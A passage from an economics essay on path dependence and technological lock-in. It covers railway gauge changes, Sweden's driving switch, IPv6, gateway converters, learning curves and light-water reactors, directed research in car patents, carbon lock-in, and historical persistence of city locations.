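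So shippers got better service but no cheaper freight, and the companies that paid for the reversal kept most of the gain. Gross argues that the cartel probably made the conversion possible at the time, and also limited how much trade grew afterwards. The second claim is harder to test, since his traffic records end in 1890 and trade may have taken longer to respond. As for the first, other regions dealt with differences in gauge without a cartel. Two American railways paid a large part of the cost when a Canadian line between them added a third rail for their trains. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines in Ohio and New Jersey, in one case for 999 years, and then changed their gauge itself. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect this behaviour. In the South, though, the cartel organised the conversion, and Congress banned its main method of sharing out traffic in 1887 and outlawed its price-fixing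 in 1890.

The southern railways converted in 1886 because most of the continent's track already used Stephenson's gauge, although the conversion is often celebrated as an escape from a bad standard. They gave up a broader gauge, which engineers tend to prefer, though Puffert's article describes its advantage as small. Increasing returns made the conversion worthwhile, since the South gained more from joining the larger network than it lost by narrowing its track. Puffert finds that wherever countries have settled on one gauge, it has been one of the earliest, and that no significant part of the world has broken free of its early history. The case therefore shows that joining the majority can be cheap, but it is much weaker evidence about the cost of leaving it.

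### Sweden's roads and the internet's addresses

Sweden also joined a majority when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, as its neighbours Norway and Finland already did. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. About 83% of voters opposed the change in a 1955 referendum, but Parliament approved it in 1963, and a state commission spent the next four years preparing for it. Drivers changed sides early on Sunday 3 September 1967, after a night when most traffic was banned.

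When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, workers had to alter road signs and junctions across the country. Buses needed doors on the other side, and several cities gave up their trams. The switch cost about 600 million kronor, or roughly 80 kronor per inhabitant. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, but returned to their earlier level within about two years.

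Sweden's switch to driving on the right resembles Arthur's island example, except that Sweden had a government that could by law move everyone on the same morning. David criticized Liebowitz and Margolis for omitting Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that a state can impose, and Sweden shows why that distinction matters. The adults who had voted against the change paid for it, while much of the benefit went to people who had been too young to vote in 1955 or hadn't been born. Car ownership was rising quickly, so waiting for voters to change their minds would have made the switch more expensive.

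Engineers have been trying to replace the addressing standard that most of the internet uses, with no government to set a date for the switch. Every device that communicates directly over the internet needs a numerical address, and the established system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion of them. IPv6, the successor published in the mid-1990s, has so many that running out is not a practical concern. But the two systems can't communicate directly, so a website that moved entirely to IPv6 would be unreachable for everyone still on IPv4. Early adopters therefore had to run both systems and got very little in return.

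The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published IPv6 to replace IPv4 but could not make anyone use it. The central stock of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, and in June 2012 a group of large companies permanently switched on IPv6 alongside IPv4. Google's measurements show that fewer than 1% of its users connected over IPv6 at that time. By 2025, about thirty years after the task force published the standard, the figure was a little under half. Nobody knows what the move has cost, because thousands of network operators have paid for it as part of their ordinary upgrades.

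On 1 January 1983, the ARPANET, the internet's much smaller forerunner, had made a similar change in a day, switching to the protocols that the internet still uses. It connected only a few hundred computers, and the US Defense Department, which ran it, could disconnect anyone who refused. The technical work was of a similar kind, but the later change required far more coordination.

### Converters between old and new

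Users can sometimes avoid choosing between switching together and not switching at all by using a gateway technology, a converter or adapter that lets incompatible systems work together. In 1988, David and the economist Julie Bunn wrote the best-known historical account, which covers the rotary converter in electricity supply.

Thomas Edison's companies supplied direct current at low voltage, which could not travel far without heavy losses, so each power station served only the area around it. Alternating current could travel long distances at high voltage, and transformers could then reduce the voltage for use. By the 1890s many city customers had wiring and motors built for direct current. The rotary converter, which turned alternating current into direct current, let companies supply these customers from a large, distant power station. Companies could then close their small local stations,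 or turn them into substations, without changing anything in their customers' buildings. David notes that Edison had not foreseen the converter, and David and Bunn argued that it helped to settle the contest between the two systems.

The rotary converter made it cheap to replace the power stations but also removed a reason to replace the rest of the direct-current system. New York's electricity company did not end its last direct-current service in Manhattan until 2007, 125 years after Edison opened his first station there.

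The ten-firm example shows why converters have both effects. Suppose a free converter lets firms on different standards exchange files as well as two firms on the old standard can, so each such connection is worth 1,000 dollars a year. The table shows what one firm gains or loses by switching, depending on how many of the other nine have already switched.

| Others already switched | No converter | With converter |
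|---|---|---|
| 0 | −230,000 | −50,000 |
| 3 | −80,000 | −20,000 |
| 5 | +20,000 | 0 |
| 6 | +70,000 | +10,000 |
| 9 | +220,000 | +40,000 |

The converter makes going first much less painful, but it also protects the firms that stay behind, which no longer lose their connections as others leave. A firm now gains from switching only when six others have already switched, instead of five, and the last firm to switch gains much less. If no firm wants to go first, the converter can leave everybody on the old standard more comfortably than before.

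The outcome changes if the old equipment is wearing out anyway and its replacement costs the same under either standard, because the 50,000 no longer counts. With a converter, the first firm then loses nothing by choosing the new standard and every later firm gains, so the change can happen gradually without anyone organising it. Without a converter, the first firm still loses 180,000. A converter therefore reduces the cost of reversal most where users replace their equipment regularly, and tends to prolong the old system where they would have to scrap working equipment.

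The Erie Railroad used a third rail as a converter to ease its change of gauge. Its main line across New York State had a gauge of six feet, and in 1873 the company began adding the rail so that standard-gauge trains could use the line as well. Money was short, and the work took until 1878. According to Puffert's article, more than twenty companies with 1,500 miles of connecting branch lines could then convert whenever it suited them. The Erie kept running some broad-gauge trains until the early 1880s.

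The steam hoists in the South are closer to the second way, since they made a bad arrangement tolerable for years. But their cost rose with traffic, so the pressure to convert kept growing. Converters that worked badly could even hasten a change. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried cars with adjustable wheels from 1869, found that they worked poorly, and began converting its track in 1872.

IPv4 has survived partly because network address translation lets a whole household or company share one public address. Some mobile operators use it to let thousands of customers share a few. It isn't strictly a gateway, because it doesn't connect IPv4 to IPv6, but it has the same effect on people who stay with IPv4. They avoid most of the address shortage that was supposed to push them to IPv6.

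### Reversals that nobody attempted

All of these examples come from changes that people at least began. A reversal that looked too expensive to attempt may leave only a cost estimate, or no record at all. Spain's railways still have a different gauge from those of France, and this has become more costly as the Spanish economy has joined the rest of the European Union. Puffert reports that an estimated cost of five billion dollars ruled out conversion.

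Even successful reversals can be hard to study. Gross had traffic figures for 1886 only because the cartel's commissioner had ordered tables for the members, which somebody later bound and kept. He looked for similar data on two southern railways that had converted earlier, outside the cartel, and found none.

The famous cases probably make reversal look cheaper than it usually is, because people tend to attempt the changes that promise the most for the least money. There is also a bias in the other direction, because mistakes that people correct quickly don't become famous. Before the Civil War, 13 local American railways with a total of 320 miles of track changed their gauge when they unexpectedly got the chance to connect to a larger network, and hardly anyone remembers them. Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly say that a list of well-known lock-ins leaves out those that markets corrected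 before anybody wrote about them.

The clearest record of a long failure to reverse a technical choice comes from Britain, where railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915. According to the historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, replacing the wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a sensible way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from them.

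The collieries and other customers owned many of the wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry these wagons at set rates or to compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until a large proportion of the wagons had gone. So the inequality held for the country but not for the companies that would have had to act. The wagons disappeared soon after the government nationalised the railways and the mines in the late 1940s. Before then, they were a remediable error only if changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble, which Scott did not estimate.

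## Learning by doing and the direction of research: reactors and car engines

The southern railways had no catch-up cost because most of the continent already used Stephenson's gauge. When a society wants to move to a neglected technology, that cost tends to grow the longer it waits. One reason is learning by doing, in which makers lower costs and improve quality as they gain experience. Another is that researchers tend to work on technologies that are already advanced and sell well.

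### What experience is worth

Engineers usually describe learning by doing with a curve on which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If the first unit costs C, the nth unit costs C × n^(−b). If cost falls 20% with each doubling, b is about 0.32.

Suppose the first unit costs 100. The second then costs 80, the fourth 64, the tenth about 48 and the thousandth about 10.8. If two technologies differ only in that people have built 10 units of one and 1,000 of the other, the first costs about 4.4 times as much per unit.

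A rival with a better design faces the same handicap. If its first unit costs 80, compared with 100 for the incumbent's, its advantage is worth one doubling, so it matches the incumbent's cost once its makers have built half as many units. If the incumbent has stopped at 1,000 units, the rival needs 500. If the incumbent keeps selling one unit for each of the rival's, the rival needs 1,000, because the incumbent will have reached 2,000 by then. If the incumbent sells two for each of the rival's, the rival never catches up.

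Someone also has to pay for the rival to catch up. Its first 500 units cost about 7,900 in total, whereas 500 more units of the incumbent would cost about 5,050. The difference, about 2,850, is the catch-up cost in the reversal inequality. Buyers who stayed with the rival would recover it only after a little over 5,000 purchases, and later still if they had to pay interest.

The handicap depends heavily on the rate of learning. At 10% per doubling, the technology with 10 units costs only twice as much as the one with 1,000, and the better-designed rival needs 230 units instead of 500. The rate is hard to measure, because a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will sell more, and a chart of its cost against its output will look like a learning curve. Experience can also spread between rivals. An electric car needs tyres, brakes and a body, so its makers do not have to learn everything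 from the beginning.

### How a submarine reactor came to dominate power stations

Cowan (1990) applied Arthur's theory to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors*. A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms with neutrons. Most designs use a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant that carries the heat away. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, a series of blog posts about Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs), explains how the choice of these materials shapes the rest of the reactor.

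| Reactor | Moderator | Coolant | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Compact, with a cheap and effective coolant | Needs enriched uranium, and the fuel can melt if cooling fails |
| Heavy-water | Water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen | Heavy water | Can run on natural uranium | Heavy water is expensive |
| Gas-cooled | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Runs hotter, so turns more of its heat into electricity | Larger core |

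Light water's drawbacks mattered little on a submarine, because the US Navy had enriched uranium and needed a small reactor. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's programme, developed both a light-water design and one cooled by liquid sodium. The Navy chose light water, mainly because it was more reliable. The prototype started up in 1953, and the submarine Nautilus went to sea in 1955.

President Eisenhower had meanwhile committed the United States to developing civilian nuclear power, and the quickest way to do that was to adapt the naval reactor. The Shippingport power station, which opened in 1957, was wholly uneconomic, but it established Westinghouse as a supplier. By the 1960s the company was exporting light-water reactors to Belgium and France.

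The government paid for much of this. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10% in the early 1960s. Around 40% of the Commission's research money went to power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The study estimates that, up to 2005, this protection was worth at least as much as the Commission's total spending on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972, though it calls the figure highly uncertain. The Act did not favour any type of reactor, but light-water reactors were the ones American manufacturers had ready to sell.

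Manufacturers also subsidised the first buyers. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold a series of plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a technology's owners to do this, but both companies were promoting the reactor they already knew how to build, so their subsidies added to light water's lead. In Cowan's account, that lead was already large when a civilian market appeared, and light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready to compete.

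Most nuclear reactors still use light water. World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance*, an industry report, counts 440 operable reactors at the end of 2024. Of these, 313 were pressurised-water reactors, the type the Navy chose, and 60 were boiling-water reactors, the other light-water type. Another 46 used heavy water, and eight were gas-cooled. The number of pressurised-water reactors is still growing, while the boiling-water and heavy-water fleets have shrunk in recent years.

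### Were the other reactors better?

Cowan wrote that light water had a reputation as the inferior technology. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power, and light water won instead for largely non-technical reasons. Heavy water and graphite absorb fewer neutrons than ordinary water, and gas cooling makes better use of the heat. Light-water reactors are also particularly vulnerable to a loss of cooling, which melted fuel at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011. At Fukushima, the metal around the fuel also reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded.

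But a design that looks better on paper may not be better to build or run. Britain tried a gas-cooled alternative at full scale, with poor results. It had its own military reasons for starting with gas-cooled reactors. The first ones had to make plutonium for bombs from natural uranium, because Britain had no enrichment plant yet, and this required a graphite moderator. In the late 1960s the government chose a descendant of those reactors, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, over American light-water designs. Construction ran badly late and over budget. In 1977 the economist David Henderson estimated that the decision had cost the country up to £2.1 billion more than importing light-water reactors would have.

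Soft Machines points out that Henderson's comparison assumed a price for light-water reactors that implied about £800 million, in 1987 prices, for a station the size of Sizewell B. That station, built to an American light-water design, cost £2 billion. The AGRs also worked well past their intended lifetimes. Henderson therefore probably exaggerated the loss, but Britain's experience gives little reason to think that other countries would have saved money by choosing gas-cooled reactors. Sizewell B was the only station of its design in Britain, so it is a poor guide to what a long series would have cost.

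Murakami (2021), in *A historical review and analysis on the selection of nuclear reactor types*, argues that customers had good reasons to choose light water reactors. These reactors use common materials such as water, concrete and stainless steel, which allowed companies worldwide to share what they learned from many reactors, including those that had severe accidents. This explanation partly overlaps with Cowan's. The common materials are a merit of the design, but the advantage of shared experience grows with the number of reactors and would have helped any type that had spread as widely.

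Operators do seem to have learned a great deal. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) shows that the average capacity factor (a reactor's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year) has risen in every decade since the 1970s, reaching 83.7% in 2025. The evidence on construction is less encouraging. Of the reactors that started supplying electricity in 2025, one in China had taken 62 months to build and one in India 163. The Association attributes China's speed to building standardised designs in series, which suggests that a large number of reactors worldwide does not help a builder much without a steady run of similar projects at home. Light water's lead therefore probably rests more on a proven operating record, and on staff, suppliers and regulators who know the design, than on cheap construction.

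No one has proved that the rival designs were better, because none of them got comparable experience. The Navy's choice was sensible for submarines, and nobody in the 1950s could have known how each design would turn out after decades of use. Choosing light water for power stations was therefore at most an error in hindsight. The choice still fits the kind of lock-in that Arthur thought most common, because power companies kept a reactor that had suited submarines.

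Moving away from light-water reactors would be slow. If reactors followed the 20% learning curve, a rival whose first unit was 20% cheaper than the first light-water reactor would need about 190 units to match the current cost of light-water reactors, of which 373 are in operation. Builders started only 11 reactors in 2025, so this would take 17 years even if they all switched. With slower learning the rival would need fewer units, but each of the early ones would still be very expensive. In 2020 the US Department of Energy began funding several designs that do not use light water. Energy Intelligence, a trade news service, names TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium and X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 as the leaders. It also reports that NuScale's small reactor, which does use light water, had fallen more than a decade behind the licensing schedule the company gave in 2008. A more unusual design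 is unlikely to be easier to license.

### Where researchers choose to work

Learning by doing is a by-product of production, but firms also choose what to research. In 2012, Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous published the best-known model of this choice between clean and dirty technologies. In their model, an economy produces goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy, and a fixed number of scientists choose which to improve. Scientists who succeed make a machine in their sector more productive and earn the profit from it for one period.

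Scientists earn more in the more advanced sector because each discovery builds on better machines, and more in the larger sector because they have more customers there. Prices have the opposite effect, because the less advanced sector produces less of its input, which makes the input more expensive and improvements to it worth more. Whether this outweighs the other two effects depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users swap one input for the other when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, and using more of one makes the other more valuable.

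If research is equally difficult in both sectors, and one period's discoveries are small, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

(clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where ε is the elasticity of substitution and α is the share of machines in production. The table takes α as one-third and assumes that the clean technology is half as advanced as the dirty one.

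| Elasticity of substitution | Reward for clean research, as a share of the reward for dirty research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 79% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 2% |

When the inputs are good substitutes, scientists work on the technology that is already ahead, which increases its lead. When the inputs are complements, scientists work on the technology that is behind, and the gap closes without help. So increasing returns in research should produce lock-in only between technologies that can replace each other.

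In the model, delay also means that the government needs a larger subsidy for longer. Suppose that the elasticity is 3 and that whichever technology the scientists work on improves by 2% a year. A government that acts now has to make clean research about 2.5 times as rewarding as it would otherwise be. Once the scientists have moved, the clean technology takes 35 years to catch up, and after that they keep working on it without a subsidy. If the government waits ten years, it has to make clean research about 3.3 times as rewarding, and catching up takes 45 years.

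When the clean and dirty inputs are good substitutes, lock-in therefore happens more easily, but a temporary policy is enough to escape it. Gui and Dai (2026), whose *Power Couple?* models AI's demand for electricity, summarise the 2012 result as showing that well-designed climate policy can redirect innovation and that the transition can continue after governments relax the policy. With weaker substitutes (an elasticity between 1 and 1.5 in this example), a temporary policy is not enough, because progress in the clean technology makes the economy grow, and the growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input.

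These results depend on strong assumptions. Scientists are short-sighted because their profits last only one period, whereas a company that expects strict climate rules in fifteen years has a reason to start clean research today. Scientists also learn only from earlier work in their own sector, although a hybrid car uses ideas from both. Relaxing either assumption would make the dirty technology's lead less secure. The number of scientists is also fixed, so more clean research always means less dirty research, a prediction that patent studies can test.

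### Patents for car engines

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested these ideas on the car industry. The study drew on a database of nearly all patents worldwide since the mid-1960s. It kept only inventions patented at all three major offices (the European, Japanese and American ones), since firms rarely pay for all three to protect a minor one. It counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. The dirty patents include some "grey" ones that make petrol engines more efficient. Their effect on emissions is unclear, because a car that is cheaper to run also sells better.

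The researchers then tried to explain how many clean patents each firm applied for in a given year. They used the previous year's fuel price, the firm's own stock of clean and dirty patents, and the patents of other firms in the countries where its inventors worked. They did the same for dirty patents.

Aghion and colleagues gave each firm its own fuel price, based on the countries that mattered most to its business. General Motors sells disproportionately in the United States and Toyota in Japan, so a rise in Japanese fuel tax affects Toyota more. Comparing firms in the same year removes much of the influence of the wider economy. An earlier study by David Popp had found that energy prices and past knowledge both influenced energy-saving patents in the United States, but it used national totals, so a recession or boom could have affected both prices and patents.

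Higher fuel prices, including tax, led firms to patent more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Barbieri applied a different method to car patents from 1982 to 2008 and also found that higher fuel prices redirected patenting.

Aghion and colleagues also found that firms that had patented many dirty inventions went on to patent more of them, and the same was true of clean inventions. In their model, the strength of this tendency depends on two opposing effects. A firm with good petrol engines has a large share of the market, so each improvement applies to more cars, but its engines are already good, so each improvement adds less. The first effect is larger if customers switch easily enough between clean and dirty cars.

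Firms were also more likely to patent clean inventions if their inventors worked in countries where other firms had done so, and the same was true of dirty inventions. Other firms' past inventions therefore influence even a new company with no history of its own, because it hires from the same pool of engineers.

The fuel-price result is more convincing than the other two because a car company has little control over fuel taxes in the countries where it sells. The other results are harder to interpret because firms differ in lasting ways that have nothing to do with path dependence. A company that employs many chemists may patent batteries every year without the first patent having caused the next. Researchers can adjust for these differences, usually by using each firm's patents from before the study period, but the correction is imperfect. Firms in the same country also share schools, subsidies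 and regulations, which could produce the local effect even if they never learned from one another.

### Standards, taxes and newer patents

Most of this research ended before electric cars became common. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied car patents from 2000 to 2016 and separated the effects of fuel taxes, pre-tax fuel prices and emission standards. Governments usually announce a standard years before they enforce it, so its current level is a poor measure of the pressure on firms. Rozendaal and Vollebergh instead measured how much the average manufacturer had to improve each year to meet the latest target in time. If the average car emits 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and the limit will be 130 grams in six years, the pressure is 5 grams a year. If the average car already meets the limit, the pressure is zero.

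By this measure, standards strongly increased patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles, and fuel taxes also contributed. Two earlier studies had found no effect of standards on clean patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh attribute this partly to how those studies measured standards and partly to the standards themselves, which for most of the period required nothing new of the average firm. Research into radically new technologies increased after the United States and the European Union changed their rules around 2010.

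Neither taxes nor standards seem to have reduced dirty patenting, although higher pre-tax fuel prices did. This does not fit well with the model that has a fixed number of scientists, where more clean research means less dirty research. Car companies facing strict standards apparently hired more researchers or moved them from other work, so clean research grew while petrol engines went on improving. This is cheaper for the companies than abandoning their old expertise, but clean technology then has to catch up with a rival that is also improving, as in the learning-curve example.

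Electricity provides a test of whether old and new technologies are substitutes. *Which Fossil Fuel Taxes Promote Innovation in Renewable Electricity Generation?* (Lazkano and Pham, 2019) examined patents from firms around the world between 1963 and 2011. A 10% rise in the price of coal reduced renewable innovation by 3.6%, while the price of natural gas had no significant effect. Lazkano and Pham explain that grids need power stations that can run on demand to complement renewable sources. If so, more expensive coal made renewables less useful, as the 2012 model would predict for complements. Better storage could make renewables and these power stations substitutes, so the result may not hold for later years. But a tax that works for cars could fail or backfire in a sector where the old and new technologies depend on each other.

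### How far prices can reverse the direction of research

Gui and Dai ask why lock-in lasts if policy can redirect research, and why transitions ever happen if lock-in is so strong. The car patents suggest that a firm's history makes some kinds of research more profitable than others, and that research stays locked in until prices or rules change enough to outweigh that advantage. For much of the period before 2010, the average car company faced standards that did not require it to do anything, so part of what looked like lock-in was the result of weak policy.

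Redirecting research is easier than reversing a lead, though. Suppose an industry has 900 dirty patents and 100 clean ones, and each year it adds another 90 dirty and 10 clean. A higher fuel price changes the yearly additions to 80 and 20. Clean patenting has doubled, which a study would correctly report as a strong effect. Yet after ten years the industry has 1,700 dirty patents and 300 clean ones. The clean share has risen from 10% to 15%, but the clean technology is still far behind. Whether research is reversible depends on how large the push must be and how long it must last, and estimates of how firms respond to ordinary changes in fuel prices are a weak basis for predicting either. These results also do not test the model's claim about delay, which would require comparing similar industries that acted at different times.

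Patent counts also measure only invention, not whether a country has adopted the new technology or most of what it costs to switch. That cost includes building charging points and new factories, retraining mechanics, and replacing or adapting the power stations and institutions built around fossil fuels.

Electric cars have nevertheless come back. They lost to petrol in the early twentieth century, and as late as 2010 the world had only about 17,000 electric passenger cars. By 2023, according to figures that Rozendaal and Vollebergh cite, it had over 40 million. Policy contributed, but so did demand for batteries from other industries. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for video cameras in 1991, and makers of phones and laptops then bought them in large numbers for two decades, so buyers of consumer electronics paid for much of the learning. Light-water reactors had benefited in a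 similar way from their use in submarines. Steam engines for cars and small gas-cooled reactors had no such buyers in other industries, so anyone reviving them would have had to pay the whole cost of catching up.

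## Long-lived infrastructure: energy systems and cities

Power stations last for decades, and roads and cities for much longer. A durable structure narrows later choices for as long as it stands, and for far longer once people have built businesses, written rules and arranged their lives around it.

### How carbon lock-in works

An owner who has paid for a power station will keep it running as long as its fuel and upkeep cost less than a replacement, including construction. Puffert uses this rule to explain why obsolete equipment stays in service. Suppose an old coal station costs 35 dollars to run for each megawatt-hour it produces. Including construction, a new coal station would cost 75 dollars per megawatt-hour and a new solar farm 45. The owner would keep the old station running, even though solar is the cheaper choice for a new plant. This lock-in ends when the station wears out or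 the cost of new solar falls below 35 dollars.

In 2000 Gregory Unruh, a management scholar, argued that dependence on fossil fuels lasts much longer than any single power station, and called this carbon lock-in. He attributed it to a "techno-institutional complex", which Gui and Dai describe as a web of infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investment.

American motoring is an example of lock-in. In 1956 Congress set aside federal fuel taxes to pay for motorways. People drove more on the new roads, which raised more tax to build more roads. Builders put houses and shops where only a car could reach them, and garages, oil companies and motorists' clubs had reason to defend the arrangement. A better engine does not undo this by itself. Electric cars, for instance, burn no petrol, so they need a different way of paying for the roads.

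In 2016 the geographer Karen Seto and her co-authors divided carbon lock-in into infrastructural, institutional and behavioural kinds. The table illustrates the division.

| Kind | Example | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructural | Power stations, pipelines, street plans | Replacing or converting the structures |
| Institutional | Contracts that guarantee payments to power stations | Changing the rules and perhaps compensating those who relied on them |
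| Behavioural | Households that drive everywhere because there is no bus, in a town with no bus because everyone drives | Changing many people's habits at about the same time |

Institutional lock-in is often deliberate, because companies lobby for rules that protect what they have already built. The law also helped to keep Britain's small coal wagons in use. Different kinds of lock-in strengthen one another. For example, households in a suburb without buses buy cars, and councils that answer to drivers build more roads.

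### Emissions from equipment already built

Committed emissions are the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release over the rest of its life if its owners keep using it as before. A one-gigawatt coal station running at half capacity on average emits about 4 million tonnes a year. If it has 25 years left, its committed emissions are about 100 million tonnes.

In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the rest of their expected lives, or about eighteen years of fossil-fuel emissions at the current rate. Power stations that companies had proposed but not yet built would add 188 billion. At the time, people could emit only another 420 to 580 billion tonnes and still have a fair chance of keeping global warming to 1.5°C.

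These forecasts depend on how long owners keep their equipment and how hard they run it, so Tong and colleagues' estimates for existing equipment range from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes. The coal station above would emit 50 million tonnes instead of 100 million if it ran at a quarter of its capacity instead of half, and 20 million if it also closed after ten years.

Cheap solar power and batteries make such changes more likely. The prices of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries both fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s. Once building and running a new solar farm costs less than running an old coal station, it pays to use the solar farm whenever the sun shines, even though the owner has already paid for the coal station. Batteries store solar power for the evening, and in California they now supply much of the evening electricity that used to come from gas.

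The incumbents have already lost market share in some countries. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last British coal station closed in 2024. A carbon price, cheap gas and wind farms contributed more to this decline than solar did. In Pakistan, where grid electricity had become expensive, households and businesses imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. But the government had promised to pay many power stations for being available, whether or not they ran, so the customers who stayed on the grid had to cover those payments. Solar panels can replace a power station's output within a few years without ending its contracts.

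Worldwide, renewables have so far mostly met new demand instead of replacing existing power stations. Coal-fired generation reached a record in 2024. In the first half of 2025, renewables generated more electricity than coal for the first time, according to the research group Ember, but coal generation fell only slightly. New demand can also keep old stations open, and Gui and Dai cite reports of utilities postponing closures to supply data centres. Infrastructural lock-in in electricity therefore looks weaker than Tong and colleagues' central estimate implies, but it persists.

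### Why an old city proves little

Cities outlast their buildings, but this may be because their sites remain good rather than because early choices bind later generations. A port may have stood in the same place for a thousand years because its harbour has been good all that time. If so, people starting again today would choose the same spot, and the early choice does not explain the port's location today.

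Allen and Donaldson (2020), in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, distinguish two ways history can matter. Persistence means that a temporary event has long-lived effects, which may eventually fade. Path dependence, in their stricter use of the term, means that a temporary event permanently changes the long-run outcome. A century after such an event, it is hard to tell whether a town's condition reflects persistence, path dependence, or only the town's natural advantages.

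Economists have tried to separate these explanations by studying places that lost either their natural advantage or their population but kept the other.

### Towns that outlived the rapids

Many North American towns grew up where traders had to carry their goods overland because the river was impassable, a practice called portage. Boats brought tobacco down Virginia's James River as far as the last rapids, where ocean-going ships waited to load it. Merchants settled there, and the place became Richmond. Canals and railways then removed the need to stop. On the average river, the county at the rapids had 13.1% of the river's water-transport workers in 1880 and 2.6% in 1930.

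Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied places where rivers cross the fall line, a boundary in the eastern and southern United States where rivers drop to the coastal plain. They compared areas within 15 miles of a crossing with other areas in the same river basins, controlling separately for being near a river and being near the fall line. They counted every crossing of a major river, even those with no record of trading, to avoid selecting only the towns that had succeeded.

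In 2000, counties near a crossing had about 2.5 times the population density of comparable counties. The effect was larger where the river drained more land upstream and so had more farmers sending goods down it. Density was about 4% higher where the basin was 10% larger, and the effect nearly vanished for the smallest basins. Bleakley and Lin found no significant effect when they treated places further up the same rivers as if they were portage sites.

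These towns' lead in density was more than 50 percent larger in the late twentieth century than before 1870. They outgrew counties that had been equally dense in the late nineteenth century, and since about 1930 they have grown at the same rate as other places of similar density. If they had depended on an old advantage, they should have shrunk relative to other places as it disappeared.

Old structures do not explain this either. In 1990 fewer than 15% of the houses in portage counties were more than 50 years old, compared with 20% elsewhere. Portage counties also had about as many roads and railways as other equally dense counties. Bleakley and Lin conclude that the portage solved a coordination problem. People want to live and work near one another but may not care much exactly where, and the early trade settled the location. In this account people stay because others do, which is the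 same mechanism as on Arthur's island. Bleakley and Lin could not rule out some lasting asset that they did not measure.

The study's design also limits what it can show about harm. Bleakley and Lin chose this region because the land near the crossings is much like the land around it, which makes the comparison fair. That similarity also means that people in Richmond probably lose little by living at the falls instead of thirty miles downstream. In 1993 the economist James Rauch asked whether history matters only when it matters little, and the portage towns suggest that it might.

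### Bombed cities and a divided country

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, but some cities hardly suffered. If city sizes depended on history alone, the worst-hit cities should have stayed small. In a 2002 study, Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that cities that lost more people between 1940 and 1947 because of the bombing grew faster afterwards, by about enough to cancel the loss. The typical city regained its former relative size within about fifteen years.

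Bleakley and Lin note that studies of wartime destruction in Germany and Vietnam found much the same. They suggest that natural advantages differ more between places in Japan, which has mountains and few plains, than in the flat parts of the United States.

The Japanese result fits the coordination explanation nearly as well as the geographic one, for which it is often cited. The bombs destroyed houses and factories but left the owners' rights to the land, the routes of the railways and everyone's expectation that Osaka would remain a major city. If people move to a city because they expect others to, survivors would return to the old cities. The evidence does show that even a terrible temporary loss of buildings and people is usually too small to move a city.

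Berlin had Germany's leading airport before the Second World War, but Frankfurt took over after the country's division cut West Berlin off from its surroundings. Reunification in 1990 ended that isolation, so if Berlin's old position had rested on lasting advantages, the hub should have started to return. In a 2011 paper, Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf found no sign of this in the two cities' shares of air passengers. They also argued that changes in the cities' economic circumstances could not account for the hub's move to Frankfurt. In 2024 Frankfurt's airport handled about 60 million passengers and Berlin's about 25 million.

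Air hubs are about the most favourable case for lock-in, because airlines want to fly to the airport where passengers can change to the most other flights, and because a hub takes a large investment that its owners cannot recover elsewhere. Germany's division lasted only some forty years, but it moved the country's main air hub from Berlin to Frankfurt, apparently for good. It did not move the German population to Frankfurt, and passengers probably lost little, since Frankfurt is a good place for a hub. *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* (2020), a survey from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, concludes only that history "sometimes" matters for where cities are and how large they grow.

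### A model in which history may or may not fade

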